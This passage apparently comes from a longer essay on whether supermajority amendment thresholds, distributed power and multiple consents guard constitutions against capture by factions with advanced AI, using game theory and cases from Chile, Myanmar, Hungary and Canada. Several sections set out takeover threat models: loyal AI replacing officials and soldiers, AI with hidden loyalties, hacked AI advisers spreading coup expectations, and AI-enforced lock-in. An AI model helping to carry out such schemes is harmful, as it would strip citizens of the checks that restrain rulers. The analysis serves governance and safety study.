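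The objection is much weaker against a faction with access to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones, and reported arguments about whether to keep future models inside the companies for good. Liberty quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product, who said that before its general release, the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and had brought some plans forward by six months. That lead was in software, but it shows how much a few months of sole access can help.

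Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes safety work, legal work and product design, which slow a company racing to build the next one. And as progress speeds up, the same delay in months means a larger difference in ability. Patel would forbid companies to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Forethought sees a similar danger inside the companies, where a chief executive could demand unrestricted access that most employees do not have.

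Governments can also decide who gets a model first. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the export controls behind the ban forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from the public altogether. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Officials approved the wider release on 8 July. In October the framework for such decisions was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered.

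The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, warns that an administration could use this power to give its own party the latest models before an election and keep them from its opponents. It does not allege that anyone has done this. The restrictions of 2026 were brief, and the government had security reasons for them, but they showed that a government can delay its rivals' access to a leading model without a new statute. A government has less power over models that are already open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September Washington had considered banning those models and decided against it.

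A lead of a few months matters more where amendments can pass quickly. In Hungary, where a single chamber can amend the constitution within weeks, a three-month lead could last from the first draft to the final vote. American ratification usually takes longer, so opponents in states that vote later would have AI at least as good as the AI the faction used to design the amendment. The faction would have better AI by then and could use it to lobby legislators, but it could no longer change the text. Its opponents would have had months to find out who loses from each clause and tell them.

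## The case that distributed power makes the rule bind

An amendment that falls one vote short has no legal force, but a government could still order everyone to act as if it had passed. Whether that works depends on the judges, election officials, police officers and soldiers who receive the order, and on the citizens who watch them obey it. Some economists and political scientists therefore think the size of a threshold matters much less than how many people could resist or punish a breach. They call a constitution self-enforcing if those with the power to break it find it in their own interest to obey.

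### Weingast's model

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. The basic game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler first chooses whether to respect both groups, rob one or rob both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group that resists loses something even when resistance fails, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

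Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, used this game in laboratory experiments. In their version, a robbed group loses 6 but the ruler gains only 3, because the robbery destroys half of what it takes. A ruler who robs only one group gives 1 of the 3 to the other for its support. If resistance costs each group 1 and a defeated ruler loses 6, robbing A has these results:

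| Who resists | A | B | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Only A | −7 | +1 | +2 |
| Only B | −6 | 0 | +2 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | −6 |

B does best by staying out, whatever A does. A expects this and gives in, because resisting alone would raise its loss to 7. The ruler can therefore rob one group with the other's help, although the two groups together could have prevented it. A faction does much the same when it wins over some regions with favourable clauses and leaves the burden to others.

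B has a reason to help A if the game is repeated. Suppose each group resists every breach as long as the other has always done so, but if either stays out, the ruler robs both in every later round. By staying out, B gains 2 now (1 instead of −1) but loses 6 in every later round. If B values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff today, the later losses are worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today. They outweigh the gain of 2 whenever δ is above 1/4, so B need not be very patient to defend A. The ruler foresees joint resistance and leaves both groups alone.

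The game can also settle into a much worse pattern, in which each group expects the other to stay out, the ruler robs A in every round, and neither group gains by resisting alone. A constitution helps the groups avoid this by giving them the same idea of what counts as a breach. Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) describes law more generally as a shared standard for what to punish, and argues that it needs qualities such as clarity, openness and stability to serve that purpose. A voting threshold is unusually clear. Citizens may argue for years about whether a law offends human dignity, but they can easily check whether it received the 133 votes needed for a supermajority in Hungary's parliament.

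Clear limits protect a group only if others have a reason to defend it. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, list three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution: it sets clear and public limits, it benefits both ruler and citizens, and it serves every group whose help a rebellion would need. King John disregarded the charter of 1215 within 90 days. The reissued version, completed in 1225, did restrain the crown, and they argue that only this version met all three conditions. They contrast it with a charter that John confirmed in 1201, which gave England's Jews the right to live and move freely in the kingdom. Edward I expelled them in 1290. The community was economically important, but the charter served only that small group, and a rebellion would have needed the help of others.

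### Why constitutions often fail

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. At a constant rate of failure, about 4 per cent would fail each year. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* similarly estimates that more than half of constitutions of all kinds will not reach their twentieth year. Both estimates show that a written constitution is weak protection by itself, but they can't show whether high thresholds help, because neither separates strict amendment rules from lax ones.

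Alberts and colleagues argue that the bargain survives because each side can punish the other for breaking it. Many successful transitions to democracy gave the old elite some protection against the new majority, such as extra seats, an upper chamber or a veto. A supermajority threshold can serve the same purpose. According to *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (2025), such protections make a constitution last longer when they cover groups that could disrupt it, because those groups then have less to fear from losing an election.

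The condition about disruption matters a great deal for AI. If a group can no longer disrupt the constitution, its veto remains in the text, but the majority risks little by ignoring it.

### The officials' check

Citizens may be too scattered or divided to resist, and some scholars think officials do more to restrain rulers. In *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008) trace constitutional limits to rulers' dependence on the administrators who carry out policy. They point out that officials have an advantage over ordinary citizens because officials' defiance weakens the state that would punish them.

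Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model each official's choice. Obeying an unlawful order brings the usual rewards of the job, but the official may be prosecuted or dismissed if the ruler later falls. The expected penalty is the chance that the ruler falls, times the chance of punishment afterwards, times the severity of the punishment, which rises with the official's own effort. The ruler is less likely to fall if other officials work hard, so each official's best choice depends on what the others do.

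Suppose an official gains 1 from obeying an illegal order and loses 4 if later punished for it. Obeying is then worthwhile if the chance of punishment is below 25 per cent. If nearly everyone obeys, the ruler is secure and that chance may be only 10 per cent. If nearly everyone works slowly or refuses, it may be 50 per cent. The same officials could therefore settle into either pattern under the same penalties. A well-known law can move them towards refusal, because each official knows that colleagues also recognise the order as illegal. The ruler may then prefer a lawful policy because officials would carry it out better than an unlawful one.

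Dragu and Polborn had in mind orders to commit acts such as torture. A clerk who registers an invalid amendment has less to fear from a future court than a torturer does, so that fear may be a weaker check on amendments. But officials can also expect a successor to undo the breach. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that officials have less reason to carry out unlawful acts if a law-abiding government will later refuse to enforce those acts.

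The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a distinction that fits both models. Formal (de jure) power is what the law grants, while actual (de facto) power comes from force, wealth or the ability to organise. Actual power can be short-lived. A crowd that fills the capital this week may be unable to do so next year, so its leaders try to turn its strength into formal rights while they can. A blocking minority is one such right, and it lets a group block decisions long after the crowd disperses. But if the group loses its actual power for good, its opponents may stop respecting the right.

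### When AI does the work

In Weingast's model, a ruler cannot survive joint resistance. Real rulers have been vulnerable to it because they needed soldiers to control the streets, officials to run the state and workers to produce the wealth it taxes. If AI does that work, a strike or mutiny deprives the ruler of much less.

Let p be the chance that joint resistance succeeds, and assume that the two groups always resist together when resisting is worthwhile. A ruler who robs both groups gains 6 if resistance fails and loses 6 if it succeeds, so the ruler expects to gain from robbing them when p is below 1/2. Each robbed group loses 1 by resisting and saves 6 with probability p, so resisting is worthwhile only when p is above 1/6.

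| Chance that joint resistance succeeds | What the ruler does | What the groups do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Obeys the constitution | Have nothing to resist |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | Breaks it | Resist, and usually lose |
| Below 1/6 | Breaks it | Give in |

The constitution's text is the same in all three cases, and the groups may fully agree on what it forbids. The most violent case is the middle one, where people still have enough power to fight but too little to deter the ruler. A country could pass through that stage as automation spreads.

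The ruler's own supporters lose their protection too. In the original game, the ruler had to pay B to stay out. Players in Cason and Mui's experiment learned this quickly. Early attempts to rob both groups met successful joint resistance 69 per cent of the time, and after ten rounds more than 95 per cent of robberies targeted only one group. A ruler who can defeat both groups has no need to pay either. Supporters have always faced some of this risk. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) treats a leader's temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem of politics. Rulers who will need their supporters again have a reason to pay them, but a ruler with a loyal AI workforce may never need them again.

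The officials' check could fail well before AI has replaced every official. Suppose that in the earlier example the chance of punishment is 10 per cent plus 40 percentage points times the share of the state's work that officials withhold. If officials do all the work and all of them refuse, the chance is 50 per cent, as assumed above. If AI does 70 per cent of the work, the remaining officials can withhold only 30 per cent of it, and the chance of punishment is at most 22 per cent. Even an official who expects every colleague to refuse then does better to obey. In this example, that becomes true once AI does more than 62.5 per cent of the work, when a large country might still employ hundreds of thousands of officials.

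Forethought describes the same change in armies. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots built to obey one person would let that person stage a coup without winning soldiers over. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Forethought also compares AI to oil. A government that can live on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' incomes, so it has less economic reason to keep them prosperous.

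Soldiers come late in this process, and desk officials may come much earlier. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that American presidents have always been limited in practice because one person cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees. Career officials can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist. But an AI model trained on a president's speeches and orders could be used to check whether every memo agrees with the president's wishes and to generate an opinion on matters the president has never considered. The government has already used AI to sort employees' replies to a mass email about their future in the service. Rozenshtein thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for this kind of control.

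Rozenshtein's scenario uses powers that the president already has and that current doctrine largely permits, so the threshold for amending the U.S. Constitution does not apply. The case for distributed power is stronger here than the case for high thresholds, because it explains why the same powers were less dangerous when millions of people had to exercise them.

### What could take the place of human refusal

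Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that no single person command enough military AI to carry one out. If such systems ran the state, an unlawful order would fail even if citizens were too weak to resist it. This training is technically hard because, as Rozenshtein notes, researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Forethought gives the example of military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

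A supermajority threshold is one of the easier laws for an AI system to follow because it is a number. Law-following AI therefore protects well against a faction that falls short of the threshold, but poorly against one that reaches it by bribing or threatening legislators. Human officials who saw the bribes or threats might delay carrying out the amendment even if it was formally valid. An AI system that strictly followed the law would put it into effect everywhere on the day it came into force. Developers could train systems to consider how a faction obtained its votes, but the systems would then be judging the validity of constitutional amendments, and few people would want a company's software to have that power.

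Using several independent suppliers would spread power among more people. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from more than one developer, under contracts that a government cannot change alone. A supplier could then refuse to take part in a breach, as an army unit can now. But suppliers face the same problem as Weingast's two groups. The government can punish one supplier and give its contracts to another, which does best by staying out of the dispute unless it expects to be punished next. Suppliers may also be less independent than they look, because their systems could share weaknesses if one leading developer's AI helped design them all. Open-weight models help an opposition party keep its own AI, but they also help a government do without suppliers. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped officials from using its openly available Llama model on federal employees'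 replies.

AI might also help citizens act together. It could check official counts, trace payments to legislators and tell every group within hours what it would lose under an amendment. Cason and Mui's results suggest that private communication could help a great deal. When players met new partners each round and could not communicate, rulers committed a breach in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds. The rate fell to 75.3 per cent when the two groups could privately signal whether they meant to resist, and below 45 per cent when the same players also stayed together for fifty rounds. The signal from the group that the ruler was paying mattered most, because joint resistance almost never succeeded unless that group promised to resist.

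Secrecy was a large part of this. When rulers could identify a supporter who had resisted, they usually made that person the next victim. In one version of the game without messages, the experimenters hid the players' identities from the ruler, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. A ruler with AI surveillance could remove that secrecy. Coups also often succeed by appearing unstoppable, and AI could spread that expectation even when it is false. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most officers use, so that it tells them all at the same time that the army supports the coup.

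In the model, better coordination raises the chance that both groups act, but if p is already below 1/6 when they act together, they still do better to give in. Citizens' AI is therefore most useful while the state still needs human labour.

It is uncertain how long that will last. Two of the three dangers that Forethought describes, AI built to obey one leader and AI with hidden loyalties, depend on institutions such as armies and governments adopting AI. The third, sole access to the most capable AI, could let a small group build a military force in secret even if the state's army had not automated. Forethought cites a rough estimate of $18 an hour for running a humanoid robot, which mass production might cut to less than $1. Even then, some human jobs may remain essential. If a few thousand technicians could shut down the data centres that everything else depends on, they could stop far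 more of the state's work than they do themselves. This weakens the 62.5 per cent example, which treats all work as equally important, but a few thousand people are much easier to pay, watch or replace than several million.

### Obeyed, ignored or met as a formality

The United States once had the strictest amendment threshold possible, and its politicians ignored it because too few people with actual power wanted to defend it. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, every state legislature had to approve an amendment. Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block a 5 per cent import duty that Congress wanted as security for foreign loans. In 1787 the Philadelphia convention abandoned the unanimity rule and sent its new constitution to elected state conventions, with approval by nine of the thirteen enough to put it into force. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010),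 in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, stress that later arguments about the text never denied the legitimacy of this change. According to Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, the new order was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery.

When the framers bypassed the Articles of Confederation's unanimity requirement in 1787, they needed the cooperation of elected conventions and of the people who would run the new government. A ruler with loyal AI could ignore a threshold without such cooperation, because objectors could do nothing about it. Loyal AI might also keep that ruler in power indefinitely.

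Where power is still widely spread, a faction will usually obey the rule and look for the votes. Weingast's mechanism, in which groups coordinate against a breach that everyone recognises, then does much more to ensure that the threshold is met than that the votes are freely given. A two-thirds vote won with secret payments looks like compliance, so officials have no illegal order to refuse, and citizens have no agreed signal to act on unless somebody exposes the payments. Distributed power helps most here if those who hold it include journalists, prosecutors and opposition parties who can find the evidence.

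A faction that could safely ignore the threshold might still choose to meet it. A proper vote would reassure the officials it still needs, satisfy any AI systems that follow the law, and make it harder for foreign governments to object. The faction would also have to concede little to win the missing votes. If ignoring the rule would do it 100 units of harm through unrest and lost cooperation, and it is ten votes short, it might offer concessions worth up to 10 units for each vote. If automation reduces that harm to 10 units, it will offer no more than 1 unit per vote. Legislators who hold out for more then get nothing, because the faction goes ahead without them.

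## The case that high thresholds protect whoever wins first

A faction that buys the votes it lacks for a supermajority has to do so only once. If an amendment needs a share q of the votes, any group with slightly more than 1 − q can block it, even if the amendment would repeal what the faction wrote. The faction can therefore keep its advantages with much less support than it needed to get them.

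| Share needed to amend | Share that blocks repeal | Support the faction can lose and still block |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Just over 40% | Almost 20 points |
| Two thirds | Just over 33% | Almost 33 points |
| Three quarters | Just over 25% | Almost 50 points |

The figures in the last column equal 2q − 1, so a higher threshold makes capture harder both to achieve and to reverse. People who make this argument accept that thresholds work, but they object that a threshold protects whatever constitution is in force, including one that a faction wrote for itself.

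### Chile and Myanmar

The Chilean sociologist Manuel Antonio Garretón coined the term "authoritarian enclaves" for the privileges a former ruling group keeps after losing power. A high amendment threshold can preserve these privileges for decades.

Chile is the best-known case. Augusto Pinochet's military government introduced a new constitution in 1980. It lost a plebiscite on its own future in 1988 with 44 per cent of the vote and left office in 1990, but its constitution remained in force. Nine of the 47 senators were appointees. Amendments needed three fifths of each chamber, or two thirds for the most important chapters. Laws on subjects such as education and the armed forces needed four sevenths.

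The appointed seats raised these thresholds in practice. If appointees hold a share a of a chamber and always vote to block, their opponents need q/(1 − a) of the elected seats to reach a threshold q. Three fifths of 47 senators is 29, which was 76 per cent of the 38 elected ones. The electoral system made 29 harder to reach, because each district elected two senators and a list could take both seats only by winning more than twice the runner-up's votes. A coalition that came second everywhere with just over a third of the vote would get half the elected seats. To reach 29, the democratic parties would have had to win both seats in ten of the nineteen districts. In 1989 they did so in three, which gave them 22 of the elected senators but a minority of the whole chamber.

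Congress removed these protections one at a time, voting to abolish the appointed senators in 2005, the two-seat districts in 2015 and the four-sevenths requirement in 2023. They therefore lasted about fifteen to thirty-three years after the dictatorship ended. The right gave up the appointed senators partly because centre-left presidents had begun to choose some of them. Voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, and the much-amended 1980 constitution is still in force.

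In 2008 Myanmar's army introduced a constitution that elected members of parliament cannot amend on their own. The army's commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of the members, 166 of 664, and an amendment needs more than three quarters of the votes, or at least 499, which is one more than the number of elected members. In 2020 the governing National League for Democracy, which had won a landslide in 2015, tried to reduce the army's share of seats in stages, and the officers in parliament blocked it. The army seized power in February 2021, after the party had won again. An army willing to seize power might have kept its privileges without a veto, so Myanmar is weak evidence that the threshold itself protected them.

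In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that about two thirds of new democracies since 1800 began under constitutions that the outgoing regime had written. These democracies redistributed less wealth than those that wrote their own. Thresholds may explain only part of this, since an elite strong enough to dictate a constitution can also resist taxes in other ways. Albertus and Menaldo also found that countries are more likely to shed such constitutions after the old leaders have died.

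### Hungary's cardinal laws

In Hungary, a faction reached the threshold by winning a competitive election. The country had required a two-thirds majority for certain statutes since its transition to democracy in 1989–90. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026), the rule was meant to force parties to compromise on matters such as the courts, elections and citizenship. The Constitutional Court made the category easier to extend than to reduce, according to Szentgáli-Tóth's *Some Constitutional Dimensions of Legislation with Supermajority in an Illiberal Context* (2025). When parliament tried in the mid-1990s to change minor provisions of these laws by simple majority, the court ruled that even those changes needed two thirds. Two legal scholars called this a "one-way street".

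Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. It renamed the statutes that required a two-thirds vote cardinal laws and added new subjects, including pensions, some taxes, and migration and asylum. Verfassungsblog puts the total at more than thirty laws, while Molnár (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, reports that Fidesz made several hundred over the years. The larger figure may include laws that amended earlier ones. Fidesz expected that a later government with an ordinary majority could not undo its policies. Such a government could win an election comfortably and still be unable to change the pension rules. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, raised concerns about the extensive use of cardinal laws as early as 2011.

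Fidesz, however, kept the two-thirds threshold and changed the electoral system to favour the largest party. In April 2026 that was Péter Magyar's Tisza, and everyone else together won 58 seats, nine short of a blocking minority. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would still have had 132 seats, a large majority, but it would have needed other parties' votes to change Fidesz's constitution.

The new majority acted quickly. On 15 June parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment by 135 votes to 50, with six abstentions. It bars anyone who has been prime minister for a total of eight years from holding the office again. The limit covers every term since 2 May 1990 (Brussels Signal, *Magyar bars Orbán return with eight-year limit on prime ministers*, 2026). Orbán has served for twenty years (Bayer, *Magyar erhöht Hürden für Orbán-Comeback*, 2026), so he cannot return as prime minister. He joked that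 parliament had passed a "Lex Orbán" (Washington Examiner, *Hungary changes constitution to ban Viktor Orban reelection*, 2026).

The Seventeenth Amendment, which ended President Tamás Sulyok's mandate, followed in July. A Fidesz majority had elected him to a five-year term in 2024, and Magyar accused him of serving the previous government. Sulyok asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on the plan. His submission, Sándor Palace's *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), argued that the rules for removing a president had hardly changed since the transition and that no European body had ever criticised them. Parliament voted on the amendment before the commission answered. Sulyok then signed it, saying that there were "no constitutional means of acting against this amendment", according to Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026).

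In August parliament chose András Baka, a former head of the supreme court, as the new president (The Irish Times, *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president*, 2026). Baka had once lost office by the same method, when Fidesz's new constitution ended his term at the supreme court three and a half years early. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that this had violated his rights.

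Critics of the new government focus on that resemblance. Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up*, argues that the commission's opinion would have arrived within another six weeks and might well have accepted the removal as a justified exception. Sadurski describes Magyar as turning Fidesz's own supermajority weapons against it. According to Spike, the politicians whom the amendment bars from the next parliament include Gergely Gulyás, who resigned as leader of the Fidesz group over the change. Magyar replies that Tisza promised during the campaign to remove Sulyok and that voters gave it a clear mandate. Hartwich also concedes that the eight-year limit applies to Magyar, and that the limit on members of parliament will one day remove Tisza's veterans.

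Both limits now have the protection that Fidesz's rules used to have. If Fidesz recovers and wins 120 seats, it can form a government, but Orbán cannot lead it unless 13 members of other parties agree to lift the ban.

But the Seventeenth Amendment also reduced the number of subjects that need a cardinal law. Before the vote, Molnár listed the laws due to lose that status, among them those on farmland, the central bank, the state audit office and the national coat of arms. The government said that two-thirds rules constrained any democratic majority too small to change the constitution. It kept them for what it considered essential to constitutional democracy, such as the right to vote and the working of the Constitutional Court. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) confirms that the final text narrowed the range of two-thirds laws.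 Tisza could have written its own policies into cardinal laws, as Fidesz did, but it chose to give future governments more freedom, including those led by its opponents.

### How AI could stop a return

Hungary is the best evidence that a captured constitution need not last. Fidesz built its order with two thirds of the seats, and sixteen years later Tisza used the same majority to begin dismantling it. Tisza could do this because it was free to campaign, officials counted the votes honestly and Orbán accepted the result. It also benefited from an electoral system that Fidesz had designed to favor itself.

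In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove the usual reasons regimes end: leaders die and their successors want something else, subordinates rebel, or foreign enemies win a war. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. An institution run by AGI would avoid several of these problems. Its systems would not age. It could store its goals digitally, with enough backups to correct errors, and consult a copy of the original system in doubtful cases. With loyal AI in place of soldiers and officials, it would have little to fear from mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

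An amendment threshold would need to hold for only a few generations to do great harm, and AI could close some of the usual ways of escaping it. If countries tend to abandon an autocrat's constitution after the old leaders die, AI systems that carry on those leaders' wishes would remove that opportunity. Courts can also loosen a threshold through reinterpretation. Szentgáli-Tóth argues that a more active Constitutional Court could narrow Hungary's cardinal laws without any amendment, which would help governments that lack a two-thirds majority. But if the faction assigned interpretation to an AI model trained on its own reading of the text, later judges could not change that reading.

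A faction could also use AI to design its defences better than Fidesz did. Fidesz's electoral rules rewarded the largest party, even if that was a rival, while Chile's protected the runner-up, which suited a regime that had just lost a plebiscite. AI could simulate thousands of future elections under many electoral systems and find one that gives the faction a third of the seats in nearly all of them. Suppose opponents have a 10 per cent chance at each election of winning enough seats to repeal an enclave. The enclave will last ten elections on average, or forty years if elections come every four years. If better design and campaigning reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the average rises to four hundred years.

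In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. A four-year parliamentary term would then contain forty years' worth of progress at the old rate before voters had their next chance to remove the faction. The paper recommends acting beforehand, by spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It also warns that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before the rapid progress begins.

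This argument is much stronger for some AI advantages than for others. Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what would be technically possible, and they assume both AI that reliably pursues its given goals and an institution that no outside power can defeat. A party whose campaign software is a few months ahead has neither. Fidesz lost after sixteen years in power despite complete control of public broadcasting, so large advantages in persuasion do not always last. A government that controls the AI its army and administration depend on would be far harder to dislodge, with or without an amendment threshold.

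### The defenders' answer

Defenders of high thresholds can set aside much of the evidence from Chile and Myanmar, because neither constitution came out of a real supermajority process. Pinochet held Chile's 1980 plebiscite without an electoral register. Myanmar's generals held theirs about a week after a cyclone had killed more than 100,000 people, and announced that 92 per cent had voted in favour. A regime that can impose a constitution can choose any amendment rule it likes. These cases show that dictators find high thresholds useful once they hold power, but show little about whether a threshold can stop a faction from taking power.

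With a lower threshold, a faction with 51 per cent could do immediately what Fidesz needed two thirds to do. Suppose that at each election a faction has a chance c of capturing a sound constitution, and its opponents have a chance u of undoing an existing capture. Over a long period, the country spends a share c/(c + u) of its time under a captured constitution. If a higher threshold reduces both chances from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, that share stays at one half. But the first capture comes after fifty elections on average instead of ten, which is a large benefit to a country whose constitution is sound today.

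The lock-in argument makes this benefit larger. If AI reduces u to zero, no capture ever ends, and the only protection left is a low c. A decisive lead in AI may also be temporary. If the danger lasts for five elections, the chance of a capture over those elections is 41 per cent when c is 10 per cent, and about 10 per cent when c is 2 per cent. Defenders can therefore accept everything Finnveden and colleagues say and still want a high threshold in place before any faction gains such a lead.

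Their answer depends on the threshold keeping c low, which it did not do in Hungary, where one party has won two thirds of the seats at each of the last five elections. The rule has barely slowed a faction gaining power there, but it could easily have protected one that later fell back to 67 seats, the number needed to block a two-thirds vote.

A constitution could also let a simple majority repeal any clause that favours a particular party, army or company. But somebody would have to decide which clauses those are, and a hostile majority might call judges' security of tenure a privilege. Expiry dates avoid that dispute. If every amendment lapsed after ten years unless a supermajority renewed it, a faction would have to reach q every ten years to keep its privileges, and a blocking minority could end them instead of preserving them. But a minority could also make good amendments lapse by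 refusing to renew them, and a faction that had the votes could abolish the expiry rule in its first amendment, unless that change also needed the consent of a body it did not control.

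## The case for several consents and for delay

A faction with enough votes in one chamber can abolish any safeguard that depends on that chamber alone. Many constitutional designers therefore want amendments to win consent from several bodies whose members are chosen by different people, in different places and years. They hope that no single popular majority, however large at one time, will control all of these bodies.

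### What independence is worth

Suppose a faction has a 30 per cent chance of capturing any one body. If an amendment needs the consent of three such bodies and the outcomes are independent, the faction captures all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Suppose instead that half the time a single cause, such as a national landslide, decides all three together. The chance becomes ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.027, which is about 16 per cent.

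Adding bodies does little to lower this chance. A fourth would reduce it only to 15.4 per cent, and no number of further bodies could bring it below 15 per cent. Keeping three bodies but making them different enough that a common cause decided only a fifth of cases would reduce it to 8 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the 38 of 50 states that must ratify an amendment to the US Constitution. If each state independently ratifies with probability 0.6, the amendment succeeds 1.3 per cent of the time. At 0.75 it succeeds about half the time, so a campaign that gains 15 points in every state improves its chances nearly fortyfold. If the probability stays at 0.6 but half the time a common cause makes all the states decide the same way, the amendment's chance is about 31 per cent.

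These figures assume that each state votes only once on the amendment. In practice, a state that refuses can vote again, while a state that has ratified may find it hard to withdraw. Ohio and New Jersey both tried to take back their ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, and Congress counted them anyway. If every state that refuses gets a second, independent try with a 0.6 chance of success, its chance of ratifying rises to 84 per cent, and the amendment's chance of passing rises from 1.3 per cent to about 95 per cent. Second tries are rarely independent, since a legislature controlled by the amendment's opponents will usually refuse again. Still, AI would make repeated attempts easier, and letting bodies withdraw consent until the last one has voted would remove much of the benefit of trying again.

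Party discipline is the most familiar reason that states' votes may not be independent. If one party controls most of the states and its members vote as the leadership tells them, the states' votes amount to one decision counted many times. AI could also link the states' votes, because a faction's AI agents could lobby in every state capital at once and take an argument that worked on one committee to forty others the same day.

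Legislators may also take advice from the same few AI models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so one failure could affect many companies at once. The estimate covers companies, but legislatures buy from the same market. If staff in forty legislatures ask the same model to summarise an amendment and the summary omits a dangerous clause, all forty staffs could overlook it.

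### Consent from states, provinces and cantons

Four federations require regional consent as well as a vote in the national parliament. The population shares below, taken from recent censuses, are for the smallest regions that could together block an amendment.

| Country | Regional consent needed | Smallest regions that can block | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 of 50 states | 13 states | 4.4% |
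| Canada | 7 of 10 provinces, with half the population | 4 provinces | 6.5% |
| Switzerland | A majority of 23 cantonal votes | 11½ cantonal votes | 18% |
| Australia | A majority of voters in 4 of 6 states | 3 states | 20% |

Switzerland and Australia put amendments to a referendum and also require a national majority. A bare majority within each blocking region is enough to stop an amendment, so about 9 per cent of voters in Switzerland or 10 per cent in Australia could in theory block one that everyone else wanted. Real blocking minorities are larger because small regions seldom all agree. Vermont and Wyoming, for example, both have tiny populations but vote very differently.

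Australian voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposals to amend the constitution. Five of the failed proposals had a national majority, including a 1977 plan to hold elections for both chambers together, which won 62 per cent of the vote but lost in three states. It is hard to see which minority needed protection from simultaneous elections, even if a designer could describe the defeat as protecting one.

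An amendment can also win the consent of enough regions without the consent of most people. The twelve largest American states hold about 60 per cent of the population, so the other 38 states, with 40 per cent, could ratify an amendment over their objections. The two-thirds vote in the House of Representatives makes this unlikely when Congress proposes the amendment. A faction that had already written its privileges into the constitution could prevent repeal by holding one legislative chamber in each of the 13 states where that was easiest.

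Canada's Meech Lake Accord shows how requiring consents at different times can stop a change that every government involved once supported. In 1987 the prime minister and all ten provincial premiers agreed to recognise Quebec as a distinct society, among other changes. The accord needed approval from every provincial legislature within three years. Before the deadline, elections brought new governments to three provinces. Newfoundland withdrew its approval, as Canadian law allows, Manitoba never voted, and the accord lapsed in June 1990. A rule that can stop a captured set of governments will sometimes stop an honest bargain too, and the accord's supporters saw its failure as a disaster for national unity.

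### Mexico's judicial amendment

Mexico's amendment rule resembles the American one on paper, requiring two thirds of the members present in each chamber of Congress and then a majority of the 32 state legislatures. In September 2024, the governing coalition took a fiercely disputed amendment from its first vote in the lower house to ratification in eight days. The amendment removed about 7,000 sitting judges and made Mexico the first country to elect its whole judiciary by popular vote, according to Saavedra Herrera's *Bargaining Among Partners* (2026).

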